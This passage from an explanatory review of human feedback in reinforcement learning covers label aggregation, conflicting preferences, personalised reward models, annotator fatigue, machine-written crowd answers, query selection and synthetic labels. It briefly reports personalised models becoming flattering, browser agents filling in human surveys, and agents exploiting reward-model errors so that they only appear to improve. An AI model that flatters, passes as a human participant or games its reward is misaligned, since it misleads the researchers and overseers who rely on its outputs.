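| The average for each reply | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but the methods they compared also produced different amounts of data. Keeping every rating gave about three times as many examples as majority vote, while requiring unanimity removed most of the replies. It is fairer to compare averaging with majority vote, because both give one label per reply, and averaging did better. If two people call a reply harmless and one calls it very toxic, the average reflects the third rating, while the majority vote discards it. Another language model scored the toxicity, and the replies mostly concerned gender, so the effects may differ in size on other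 tasks.

Majority vote also gives the wrong answer when most annotators make the same mistake, for example by misreading unclear instructions. Extra labels then only make that answer look more certain.

### Estimating each annotator's errors

Majority vote gives a careless annotator as much say as a careful one. The *Dawid-Skene model*, from 1979, estimates each annotator's error rates and the true labels together, even if nobody knows any of the true labels beforehand. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the calculation, which usually starts from the majority vote:

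1. Treat the majority label as a first guess at the truth for each item.
2. For each annotator, estimate how often they give each label when each possible label is the true one.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each true label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The formula for the third step is

$$p(y_i = k) \propto \pi_k \prod_m \theta_m(z_{im} \mid k)$$

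where $y_i$ is the true label of item $i$, $\pi_k$ is how common label $k$ is, and $z_{im}$ is the label annotator $m$ gave. $\theta_m(z_{im} \mid k)$ is the probability that this annotator gives that label when the truth is $k$.

Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time call an episode a success, while one who is right 95% of the time calls it a failure. If successes and failures are equally common, the odds of success are

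$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} = 0.12$$

This is a probability of about 11%, so the model rejects the majority's answer. It can also correct for annotators' habits. For example, if an annotator tends to pick the reply on the left, the model gives less weight to their votes for left-hand replies.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the methods on simulated votes, with three, five or seven per item. Dawid-Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote, but only about three points more often when none of the simulated annotators was deliberately misleading. Simulated votes favour Dawid-Skene because they fit its assumptions that every item has a true label and that annotators make mistakes independently.

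The model needs enough answers from each person, as well as overlapping labels. On a five-point scale, each annotator has 20 separate error rates. Ali and colleagues' participants rated only five replies each, far too few to estimate these rates.

The model is most misleading when people have different values. If 40% of annotators consistently want the opposite of what the other 60% want, the model will estimate that the minority is nearly always wrong, so a minority vote for B will count as evidence that the true answer is A.

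Whether a team should discount someone's answers also depends on why it asked them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who provide evidence about a question from those who have the authority to settle it. An annotator who misidentifies a drug is a poor source of evidence. But if a team asks the residents of a care home how they want a robot to treat them, it shouldn't give a resident's answer less weight because it differs from the others.

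### When 60% prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B

Suppose 60% of people find A better than B by 1, and 40% find B better than A by 4. On average, B is better, because

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 4 = -1$$

Majority vote nonetheless selects A. A single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons may select either, depending on how reliably people answer:

| Rationality coefficient β | 60% group picks A | 40% group picks A | Overall share for A | Reply with higher reward |
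|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2% | 45% | B |
| 2 | 88% | under 0.1% | 53% | A |
| 5 | 99% | almost never | 60% | A |

At a β of 1, people with a weak preference often choose the option they like less, and how often they do so shows how weak the preference is. This information disappears when annotators are more reliable, so better quality control can make a pooled reward model worse at representing how strongly people feel.

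*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gives a worst-case limit for utilities between 0 and 1. If each person answers one comparison with a β of 5, then in some populations any training method can end up with only about 40% of the best possible average utility. Standard RLHF can do much worse when training also keeps the model close to its starting point. Real populations may be far from the worst case.

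The other options in the dataset matter too. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks options by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that each option wins, if every pair is equally likely to come up. Suppose everyone answers without errors. With only A and B, A wins 60% to 40%. Now add C, which everyone finds slightly worse than B:

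- The 60% group ranks them A, B, C.
- The 40% group ranks them B, C, A.

A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, so its average is 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so its average is 70%. The reward model now ranks B above A, although people's opinions of A and B have not changed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer replies that leave out a grant for poorer students. Training on everyone's comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and badly hurts the students who need it.

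A team could ask people to rate how strongly they prefer an option, but people may use the scale differently, and some might exaggerate to get their way. The team could also give each group the option it prefers. A chatbot can do that, but a household robot often has to choose one arrangement for a kitchen that several people share.

### Reward models that predict a spread

A reward model can flag disputed cases by predicting a range of judgements. Zhang, Wang and colleagues treat the reward of each reply as a bell curve with its own mean, $\mu$, and standard deviation, $\sigma$. The difference between two replies then follows

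$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

where $\rho$ allows for similar replies getting similar scores. A difference of less than 0.5 either way counts as a tie, and one above 1.5 as a strong preference. Training adjusts the curves until the predicted shares of each answer match those of the annotators.

Suppose A's mean is 0.2 higher than B's. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 83% of people will call it a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call it a tie, while 26% will strongly prefer A and 20% will strongly prefer B. An ordinary reward model would give the same gap of 0.2 in both cases.

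On MultiPref, this model picked the preferred reply 66% of the time, about as often as an ordinary reward model. Given one pair of replies on which people strongly disagreed and one on which they agreed, it rated the disputed pair as more divisive 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing. This improvement is too small to rely on for individual replies.

The extra cost comes from getting several labels per comparison. HelpSteer2 has three to five labels for each pair. A model trained on repeated labels can estimate disagreement on new pairs without further labeling. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) found four public datasets, of roughly 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons, with enough repeated labels to train one.

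A team can use the spread to avoid replies that some people would strongly object to. Siththaranjan and colleagues combined some annotators' judgements of helpfulness with other annotators' judgements of harmlessness. When they penalised replies with a wide spread, the reward model preferred harmful replies much less often on prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training.

However, a single bell curve can't represent two groups with opposing preferences. In the 60/40 example, the difference in reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2.4. A bell curve with those values implies that 34% of people prefer A, but 60% actually do.

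### Reward models for individuals and groups

A personalised model learns what each user wants. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that gives each user a short list of weights. These weights mix a set of components that all users share, and the result steers the language model's replies. Because the components are shared, the system doesn't have to learn each person's tastes from scratch. New users get a generic profile.

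This is one of the few tests with the actual people whose preferences a model had learned. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 participants from 52 countries, two years after they had rated replies for a dataset called PRISM. Without knowing which model was which, participants talked to four and chose the best opening reply:

- They chose the personalised model 31.8% of the time.
- They chose a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings 28.5% of the time.
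- They chose the original model 22.0% of the time.
- They chose a model with a description of the user in its prompt 17.7% of the time.

After full conversations, participants rated the personalised model only 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale. Most of the improvement came from training on a diverse group of people, which doesn't require a separate profile for each user.

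Personalisation might help more with more data. The median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) warns that a failure to find individual differences in PRISM could simply reflect the small samples. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tries to reduce the data each user must provide by training a reward model to adapt quickly, but on one dataset it still uses 50 comparisons from each new user, which would take 50 minutes at an assumed minute each.

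Personalised models can also learn people's weaknesses. Both models trained on PRISM ratings were more flattering than the other two and more inclined to act like a friend. Participants rewarded these traits in short conversations, but Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects.

Grouping people requires less data from each person, because members share a reward model. Ali and colleagues found that men rated the same replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings became slightly less toxic than models trained on men's. But agreement within each group was low, at 0.33 to 0.44 on *Krippendorff's alpha*, a measure similar to kappa that allows for more than two annotators. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites earlier research arguing that values vary much more within countries than between them. A reward model for women, conservatives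 or Brazilians will therefore misrepresent many people in the group.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn survey answers from 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 preference examples, and trained models for individual countries. In India, Brazil and Japan, 176 people judged these models' replies more typical of their national values than other models' replies. The evaluators didn't say which replies they personally preferred, so this isn't evidence that the models serve individuals better.

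Even a large and varied group can't express its differences if all the replies it chooses from are alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and compared their preferences with the replies of 21 language models. The models' replies nearly always reflected secular values and individual freedom. Only 15% of sets of four replies sampled in the usual way included one with traditional values. Asking a model to write four replies with diverse values raised the share to 60%, without extra human time.

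The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. They paid annotators $28 to $90 an hour. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so other teams can study disagreement on the same question.

### Tired annotators

People's accuracy can change within a session, although Dawid-Skene assumes fixed error rates. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows individual annotators through a photo-labelling task in which people averaged 94.9% accuracy. One annotator was almost perfect for about 120 photos and then got much worse. A single error rate for that person would be too high for the early labels and too low for the late ones. The researchers picked annotators who drifted, so the example doesn't show how common drift is.

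An *attention check* is a question that anyone paying attention should get right, but it only tests attention at the moment it appears. The annotator whose performance collapsed passed six out of ten checks. Another passed eight, enough to count as attentive, but still got worse in the second half before partly recovering.

Repetitive answers are another warning sign. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked three annotators, who at first gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row on average. By the last batches this had risen to between 1.7 and 1.9, while agreement fell. But a change in the mix of items can also cause such a rise. If three labels are equally common and appear in random order, the average run is 1.5. If one label makes up 60% of the items and the others 20% each, even a perfect annotator would average 1.8.

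Hidden repeats measure an annotator's consistency more directly. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked irritating phrases in research papers and unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. One gave the same label both times on 61 items and the other on 67. One annotator also called nearly twice as many recent items annoying in a batch labelled on a different day, though the rate was steady within each batch. Random ordering prevented this shift from favouring one type of paper over another, but it can't correct the overall rate, which matters if a team wants to know how often an agent fails.

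All these checks use up paid time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of its 972 judgements because of failed checks, incomplete data or other odd behaviour, so each usable judgement cost about 18% more. It also tested its models only on comparisons where people had called one reply "much better", because weaker preferences often changed when the comparison was repeated. This gives more reliable labels but leaves out the close decisions.

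### Answers written by a machine

Paid participants can now ask a chatbot to answer for them. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran a five-minute survey about drones on two recruitment platforms. They flagged people who admitted using AI, who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, or who pasted an answer to every open question. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. With so few people, the true rate on Prolific could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The flags may also be wrong, since nobody knew for certain who had used AI.

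Researchers in other fields have noticed the same problem. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online reported seeing machine-written ones. Most of the 44 recognised them by their style, but this will become harder as people write better prompts.

Simple defences have mixed results:

- When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, the flagged share fell from 8% to zero, but a drop from four people to none could be chance.
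- Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk led to worse answers. At least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless replies such as "yes" to open questions.
- Removing the fastest participants wouldn't have helped, because the people they flagged typically took longer than the others.

Open-ended attention checks were more useful. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of the flagged participants answered "sphere" or "spherical", while most others wrote "round" or "circle". Ordinary comprehension questions also helped catch some people. Chatbots answer these easily, but only 67% of flagged participants got one right, compared with 91% of the rest. The flagged participants may have used AI for the writing and clicked carelessly through everything else.

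Browser agents, which can fill in a whole survey on their own, are a newer threat. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tried three of them. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude completed more than half of the ordinary surveys but none that asked for answers without AI. Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30 such surveys. When Claude and Perplexity finished a survey, they nearly always disclosed that they were AI. But a participant could tell an agent to lie, and newer agents may behave differently.

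Participants who use a chatbot to make comparisons may leave no pasted text to detect, since they only have to click. Measuring agreement between annotators won't reveal the problem either. The written answers that Xu and Malkin flagged were more alike than the others, and people who consult the same chatbot will tend to make the same choices. This would raise kappa, and Dawid-Skene could rate these participants as the most reliable annotators. A team therefore needs to look for machine answers before it combines the labels, using evidence that doesn't depend on agreement, such as keystrokes and copying.

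## How can a small amount of human feedback go further?

Repeated labels and attention checks make each usable label more expensive, so teams also look for ways to train with fewer labels. They can choose their questions more carefully, make better use of the answers they already have, or have another AI model answer instead of a person.

### Asking where reward models disagree

A single reward model makes a prediction for every pair of segments, including pairs unlike anything it has learned from. To find the pairs on which it is only guessing, Christiano and colleagues trained an *ensemble*, a group of models that do the same job:

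1. Train three reward models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons so far.
2. Draw ten times as many pairs of segments as the person will see.
3. For each pair, have every model predict how likely the person is to prefer the first segment.
4. Show the person the pairs on which the predictions vary most, and retrain the models on the answers.

The models tend to agree where they have plenty of data and to differ where they have little. Suppose they make these predictions for three pairs:

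| Pair | Predicted chance that the person prefers the first segment | Average | Variance | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%, 92%, 95% | 92% | 0.0004 | 0.004 bits |
| B | 48%, 50%, 52% | 50% | 0.0003 | 0.001 bits |
| C | 90%, 80%, 10% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.42 bits |

The last column shows how much the answer should reveal about which model is right:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i)$$

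Here $p_i$ is the prediction of model $i$, $\bar p$ is the average of the $n$ predictions, and $H$ is the entropy of a two-way answer. The system should ask about pair C. With all three models equally credible at the start, the third model's share of the credibility falls from 33% to 6% if the person prefers the first segment and rises to 75% if they prefer the second. With pair B, either answer changes each model's share by less than two percentage points, because all three models predict nearly even odds.

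A simpler rule is to ask about the pair whose average prediction is closest to 50%, which would be pair B. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) used a rule of this kind by default. Both this rule and ensemble disagreement beat random choice on a simulated four-legged robot, but neither helped on two simpler robots. Christiano and colleagues found that asking about pairs on which the ensemble disagreed made performance worse on some tasks.

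One possible reason is that the models' predictions differ most on strange behaviour that the agent is about to abandon anyway. The ideal question is the one whose answer would most improve the agent, but finding it means predicting how the agent would behave after each possible answer, which takes far too much computation. As a compromise, *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proposes choosing questions to reduce uncertainty about the reward differences most relevant to improving the policy. Its guarantees are for a simplified problem without sequences of steps.

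### Choosing questions for real people

A robot can also choose questions about whatever its earlier teaching missed. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give the example of someone who demonstrates how to carry a mug of coffee but mostly ignores how close it comes to a person. Their system sorts the features of the task into those the demonstrations covered well, those they covered badly and those that don't matter. It keeps what it learned about the well-covered features, discards what it learned about the badly covered ones, and assumes that the rest have almost no effect on the reward. In the mug example, most of the pairs with the highest expected information then differ in distance to the person.

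In simulation, correcting the robot's mistaken beliefs scored 13% higher after five comparisons than a standard method that kept them. Twelve participants then answered ten comparisons per task. Correcting the robot's beliefs significantly improved the reward it learned, and so did telling participants which feature to look at. However, the researchers gave the system the correct sorting of features, so the study doesn't show how well people can correct a robot that has sorted them wrongly.

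Telling people where to look can also make results worse. In simulations with one badly covered feature, results improved at first, then declined. The answers taught the robot about distance to the person but not how to weigh it against the other features.

Informative questions can also take less mental effort to answer. In *CRED* (2026), 25 participants answered six comparisons per task and reported a lower mental workload with the system's questions than with those from two other methods.

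### A tenfold saving, and almost none

For language models, the evidence on choosing questions conflicts. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest saving. Its algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a standard method trained on 200,000. The standard method collects all its comparisons on replies from the original model, while the new algorithm updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 prompts. The new algorithm also uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose which replies to compare, and adds a small constant to the training signal to stop performance from collapsing. Better questions therefore account for only part of the tenfold saving.

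Asghari and colleagues also predict, by extrapolation, a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons. In their experiment, a larger reward model trained on human feedback replaced people in making the choices, and it also judged the final replies. Unlike people, the model doesn't get tired, and its answers always follow the same reward.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from selecting which replies to compare. The study used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its selection rule picked the prompts with the most unpredictable replies, then the pairs of replies with the largest estimated difference in reward. The rule produced no consistent gain over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some collapses in one small model, Gemma-2B.

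These results don't directly contradict each other. Picking pairs with a large estimated difference is almost the opposite of picking pairs on which an ensemble disagrees, so Oh and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence about ensembles. It also used models with at most seven billion parameters and labels from AI judges. Still, random choice requires no extra computation, so a team should check that a selection rule beats it before adopting the rule.

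### Asking only when learning stalls

An agent can also save human time by asking for help only when it isn't improving. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, call their version SPARQ. At each step, the agent asks the teacher for an action if all of these conditions hold:

- Its performance has dropped by more than a set amount, or hasn't improved for a set number of steps.
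- It has some of its question budget left.
- A waiting period since its last question has passed.

The agent learns from an adjusted reward:

$$r_t^{\text{eff}} = r_t + \lambda f_t - c\,q_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the task reward, $f_t$ is the teacher's feedback and $\lambda$ is the weight on that feedback. The variable $q_t$ is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 otherwise, so each question lowers the agent's reward by $c$.

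The test was a single simulated task in which a robot arm picked up a cube, with a program as the teacher.

| When the agent asks | Final success rate | Share of question budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When learning stalls | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ used half as many questions as an agent that asked at every step, but an agent that asked at random used slightly fewer than SPARQ. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute this to the simplicity of the task. The agent that always asked needed only 1.33 questions per success, which suggests that attempts lasted just a step or two and that the timing of questions could make little difference.

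A harder problem is that the rule needs a measure of progress. The simulator could supply the distance to the cube, but many interactive tasks have no such measure. A team could use the reward model's predictions instead, but those also rise when an agent learns to exploit the model's errors. The agent would then appear to improve and would stop asking for help when it needed correction.

### Exploring first and relabelling old experience

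PEBBLE saves labels by changing what happens before and after each question. An untrained agent moves almost at random, so early comparisons ask people to choose between two kinds of twitching. PEBBLE therefore lets the agent explore for 10,000 steps before anyone gives feedback. During this time, the agent gets a reward for reaching unusual states:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{(k)} \rVert$$

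Here $s_t^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest state to $s_t$ among those the agent has already visited, so the reward is higher in places it has rarely been. The agent's behaviour is therefore already varied when a person starts comparing segments.

The agent stores all its experience (states, actions and rewards) in a *replay buffer* and learns from it repeatedly. The stored rewards come from the reward model, so they go out of date whenever the model changes. Suppose a four-legged robot lifts a front leg early in training and the reward model scores the movement 0.1. Later comparisons show that the person wants it to wave, and the new model would score the same movement 0.8. Without a correction, the agent would keep learning from the old score. PEBBLE recalculates every stored reward after each update to the reward model, which takes computing time but no human time.

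On three simulated walking and running tasks, Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE between 400 and 1,400 comparisons. With 1,400, it matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. Their version of Christiano and colleagues' method received up to 2,100 comparisons but performed worse than its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward. On the four-legged robot, relabelling improved PEBBLE's performance considerably, and exploring first improved it further.

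A program answered the comparisons in those tests. The researchers also trained some agents with their own answers, including a one-legged robot that learned to backflip from 50 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 for a similar robot, but the two figures are only roughly comparable because neither team had a numerical measure of a good backflip.

Relabelling keeps old experience useful, but it adds no information about behaviour that no one has judged. If the reward model's estimate for a new behaviour is wrong, relabelling will apply that error to every example of the behaviour in the buffer. Exploring first is also much more practical in a simulator, because a real robot can break things while it explores and a participant would have to sit through it.

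Liu and colleagues use the same relabelling with scores instead of comparisons. Their system groups new trajectories by predicted total reward and picks one from the middle of each group for a person to score, so that the person sees behaviour of varying quality.

### Letting the reward model label the easy pairs

If a reward model is almost certain which segment a person would prefer, it can use its own prediction as a label. This is a *pseudo-label*. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, added pseudo-labels to PEBBLE. People, or in their tests a program, answer the pairs on which the ensemble disagrees, while the model labels pairs from the replay buffer about which it is confident. The training loss is

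$$L = L_{\text{teacher}} + \lambda \sum_j \mathbb{1}[p_j > \tau]\; L_{\text{pseudo},j}$$

where $p_j$ is the model's confidence in its prediction for pair $j$. The term $\mathbb{1}[p_j > \tau]$ is 1 if that confidence is above the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, so the model ignores its less certain guesses. Park and colleagues set the threshold at 99% or 99.9%, depending on the task. Lowering it to 95% hurt performance in the task where they tested it.

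SURF also makes extra training examples by trimming the segments in each pair to a shorter length, starting at random points, and keeping the original answer. This *data augmentation* assumes that someone who prefers one segment will still prefer it after a small trim. That is usually true of walking, but if a robot drops a cup in the last half-second, trimming can remove the reason for the answer.

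On a simulated window-opening task, SURF needed 400 comparisons to match an agent trained on the true reward, while Park and colleagues cite 2,500 for PEBBLE. On a walking task with only 100 comparisons, pseudo-labels and trimming each improved performance, and using both improved it more.

Pseudo-labels are risky when the model is confident and wrong, because training on them makes it more confident. A person is also unlikely to catch the mistake, since people only see the pairs on which the models disagree.

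### How much would these methods save with people?

The main results for PEBBLE, SURF and SPARQ rely on feedback from *scripted teachers*, which are programs with access to the true reward. Researchers use them because they are free, fast and easy to check. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) describes several variants, including one that gives the wrong answer to 10% of questions and one that leaves 10% unanswered. Unlike these random mistakes, people's mistakes depend on what they see and how tired they are.

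*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review which found that fewer than half of the preference-learning algorithms published between 2012 and 2024 had been tested on people other than their developers. In the paper's own study with eight participants, people often gave different ratings to segments with about the same true reward.

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments on simulated robots, a human comparison was between about half as useful as a scripted one and equally useful. On most Atari games, human feedback did about as well as the same number of scripted answers or slightly worse, and often matched the performance from 40% fewer scripted answers. A team that uses scripted results to plan its data collection should therefore allow for up to twice as many human comparisons. Methods that seek out difficult pairs may need even more, because people are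 most likely to make mistakes on those.

### Buying labels from an AI model

For text, an AI model can replace the human annotator. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) asked whether a fixed budget is better spent on human or synthetic comparisons. They trained three language models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on two tasks, giving helpful replies and summarising Reddit posts.

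For each synthetic example in the first task, a small language model wrote a conversation in the role of a randomly chosen type of person, followed by two possible replies. For the second task, it wrote a post and two summaries. A larger model compared each pair 32 times in random order, and the majority choice became the label. Every model first learned to imitate the preferred replies, then trained on the comparisons with DPO.

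A human pair cost an estimated $1.30, while a synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation. At those prices, $100 buys 76 human pairs, or about 9,800 synthetic pairs for helpfulness or 5,200 for summarisation. The researchers tested both sources with budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000, and bought 10,000 human pairs for $13,000.

Banerjee and colleagues measured each model's *win rate*, the share of 2,048 test prompts on which an AI judge preferred its reply to a reference reply from an existing dataset. Synthetic data produced most of its gains within the first few hundred dollars on helpfulness and usually within the first $100 on summarisation. Adding more after that had little effect or made results worse. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% at $1,000, while the share of its replies that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.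 They suggest tracking unfinished replies as a cheap way to tell when a model needs a full evaluation.

Models trained on human data improved more slowly than those trained on synthetic data. On helpfulness, models trained on HelpSteer3, the best human dataset, stayed close to their untrained level at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, Llama and Qwen beat their best results with synthetic data, but Olmo did not. On summarisation, all three models still did worse with human data than with synthetic data at $13,000. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% to 20% after 230 human pairs, recovered after about 6,000, and reached 53% after 12,000.

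Mixing human and synthetic data didn't help. The researchers spent 95–99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. Llama's win rate on summarisation was 52–56% with the mixtures, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best synthetic result. The extra data seems to have made the model worse, since a 99% split still buys 9,900 of the 10,000 human pairs and adds about 6,700 synthetic ones. The experiment combined everything in one training run, so it doesn't rule out using synthetic data first and a few carefully chosen human comparisons afterwards.

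Training on one human dataset, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), lowered models' win rates in all three families. SHP infers preferences from Reddit scores, counting a later comment as better than an earlier one if it scored higher. Limiting the data to four question-and-answer forums, keeping one pair per post and requiring a large difference in score didn't fix the problem. This may be because jokes can outscore useful answers and forum comments aren't written like an assistant's replies.

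### What the price comparison depends on

Banerjee and colleagues based the $1.30 on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers to attack chatbots and provoke harmful replies, not on what the human datasets in their own study cost. They divided that project's crowdworker costs, "at least" $60,000, by its 39,000 to 45,000 examples. The general pattern held for prices between $1.00 and $1.60, but real prices vary much more. At the $28 to $90 an hour that annotators earned for the Community Alignment dataset, $1.30 buys between 52 seconds and 2.8 minutes of work.

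Human comparisons can also be far cheaper. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of short video clips took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or about 0.7 cents each. That is less than either synthetic price, though it excludes recruitment and checking. Their annotators only judged existing clips, whereas Banerjee and colleagues' price was meant to cover whole conversations. The large price gap therefore applies to a particular kind of text data, not to human judgement in general.

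The price of the synthetic data is also partly a design choice. Judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness data, mostly because the judge voted 32 times on each pair. With one vote per pair, each pair would have cost about 0.05 cents, but the judgments would have been somewhat less reliable.

The small human datasets may also have done badly because the models barely trained on them. All the models used the same settings, with batches of 16 examples and two passes through the data. For helpfulness, a $100 data budget therefore gives about 10 updates per training stage on human data and 1,200 on synthetic data. A team with only 76 good examples could choose different settings, but the model might then memorise the examples.

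The early plateau may be due to the quality of the synthetic data. An eight-billion-parameter model wrote all of it, and one model labelled it. With stronger models, performance might plateau at a higher level, but they would also cost more.

### Did the AI judge pick the right winner?

An AI model labelled the synthetic data, and a different AI model decided which training data worked better. If the two models like the same style of writing, the judge could favour replies trained on synthetic labels. To check the judge, two of the researchers each labelled 50 of its comparisons per task. A second AI judge labelled a much larger set. The table gives the agreement, with Cohen's kappa in brackets:

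| Who was compared | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 80% (0.58) | 60% (0.21) |
| Person 1 and the judge | 72% (0.43) | 78% (0.56) |
| Person 2 and the judge | 76% (0.50) | 66% (0.30) |
| The judge and a second AI judge | 84% (0.44) | 66% (0.30) |

The judge agreed with each person about as often as the two people agreed with each other, so its choices weren't arbitrary. But with only 50 comparisons, an observed agreement of 72% is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 84%. On summarisation, the two people agreed so little that matching their rate of agreement is a weak test.

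Agreement also can't rule out a consistent bias. If the judge agrees with people on 76% of comparisons, its disagreements could cancel out, but if they all favour the trained model, that model's win rate is 24 points too high. Llama's best synthetic and human results on summarisation differ by 13 points, so a bias towards synthetic-trained models could in principle account for the whole gap. To test this, people would have to compare replies from the two kinds of model directly, without knowing which was which.

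The judge's instructions may have favoured synthetic data as well. For summaries, they weighted conciseness heavily and tone not at all. Models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens (words or word fragments), compared with 213 for models trained on human data. The two people followed the same instructions, so their agreement with the judge doesn't show that ordinary readers would prefer the shorter summaries.

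On average, 92% of the labelling model's 32 votes on a helpfulness pair matched the majority, and 88% did for summarisation. This consistency is evidence that the training labels are reliable, but it doesn't show that they are valid. Repeated votes from one model also can't reveal how much people disagree, for example, that 40% would have preferred the other reply.

### Could AI labels make live interaction cheap?

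Banerjee and colleagues' results don't transfer directly to agents that act with people. Their models learned from fixed sets of text, without live users or reinforcement learning. An AI judge can read everything in a written conversation, but a video of someone asking for a cup may not show that they can't bend down to reach it.

Cheap labels would also save less in the Playhouse than in text. Annotation accounts for at most about 55% of the combined cost of play and annotation, so even a perfect, free AI annotator would save no more than that, far less than the hundredfold price difference between human and synthetic text. The rest pays people to play with the agent, and an AI annotator can't reduce that cost unless another model replaces the human player.

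## Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

An AI annotator can replace the person who judges a recording, but someone still has to ask for the cup and react to what the agent does while the recording is made. Researchers use three kinds of model to simulate this person. Unlike a replay of a person's recorded actions, these models can respond to an agent that behaves differently from the original one, but they all still depend on real people in some way.

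| Stand-in | How it works | Human data needed to build it | What to check against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted teacher | A program looks up the true reward and answers from it | None | Whether people make the same mistakes, and as quickly |
| Human proxy | A model trained on human play acts as the agent's partner | Recorded games, often many thousands | Whether it plays as people do, even with unfamiliar partners |
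| User simulator | A language model writes the user's side of a conversation | None if it only follows a prompt, otherwise real conversations | Whether agents succeed as often with real users, and fail for the same reasons |

### Scripted teachers

A scripted teacher needs the true reward, so it works only for tasks that already have a reward function. It is useful for testing a learning method, but it can't teach an agent what people mean by "near me".

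The simplest scripted teachers never make mistakes, respond late or stop responding. In *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) list the human traits that a more realistic simulated teacher should have. It should sometimes be wrong, late or unavailable. It might also prefer praise to criticism, know only part of the task and advise mainly on that part, or change its goal over time.

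A scripted teacher that responds instantly, for example, would not have produced the late judgements that the same group suspected in its Mountain Car experiment. Adding a realistic delay requires measuring how long people take to respond, so a good scripted teacher still needs some human data.

Bignold and colleagues also ask that simulated users vary as real ones do, rather than all behaving like the average. Suppose that 40% of people always choose action A and the rest never do. A program that chooses A with a probability of 40% at every step would match their average without behaving like any of them. It would choose A ten times in a row about once in 10,000 attempts, while 40% of the people would do so every time.

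### Building a proxy for Hanabi players

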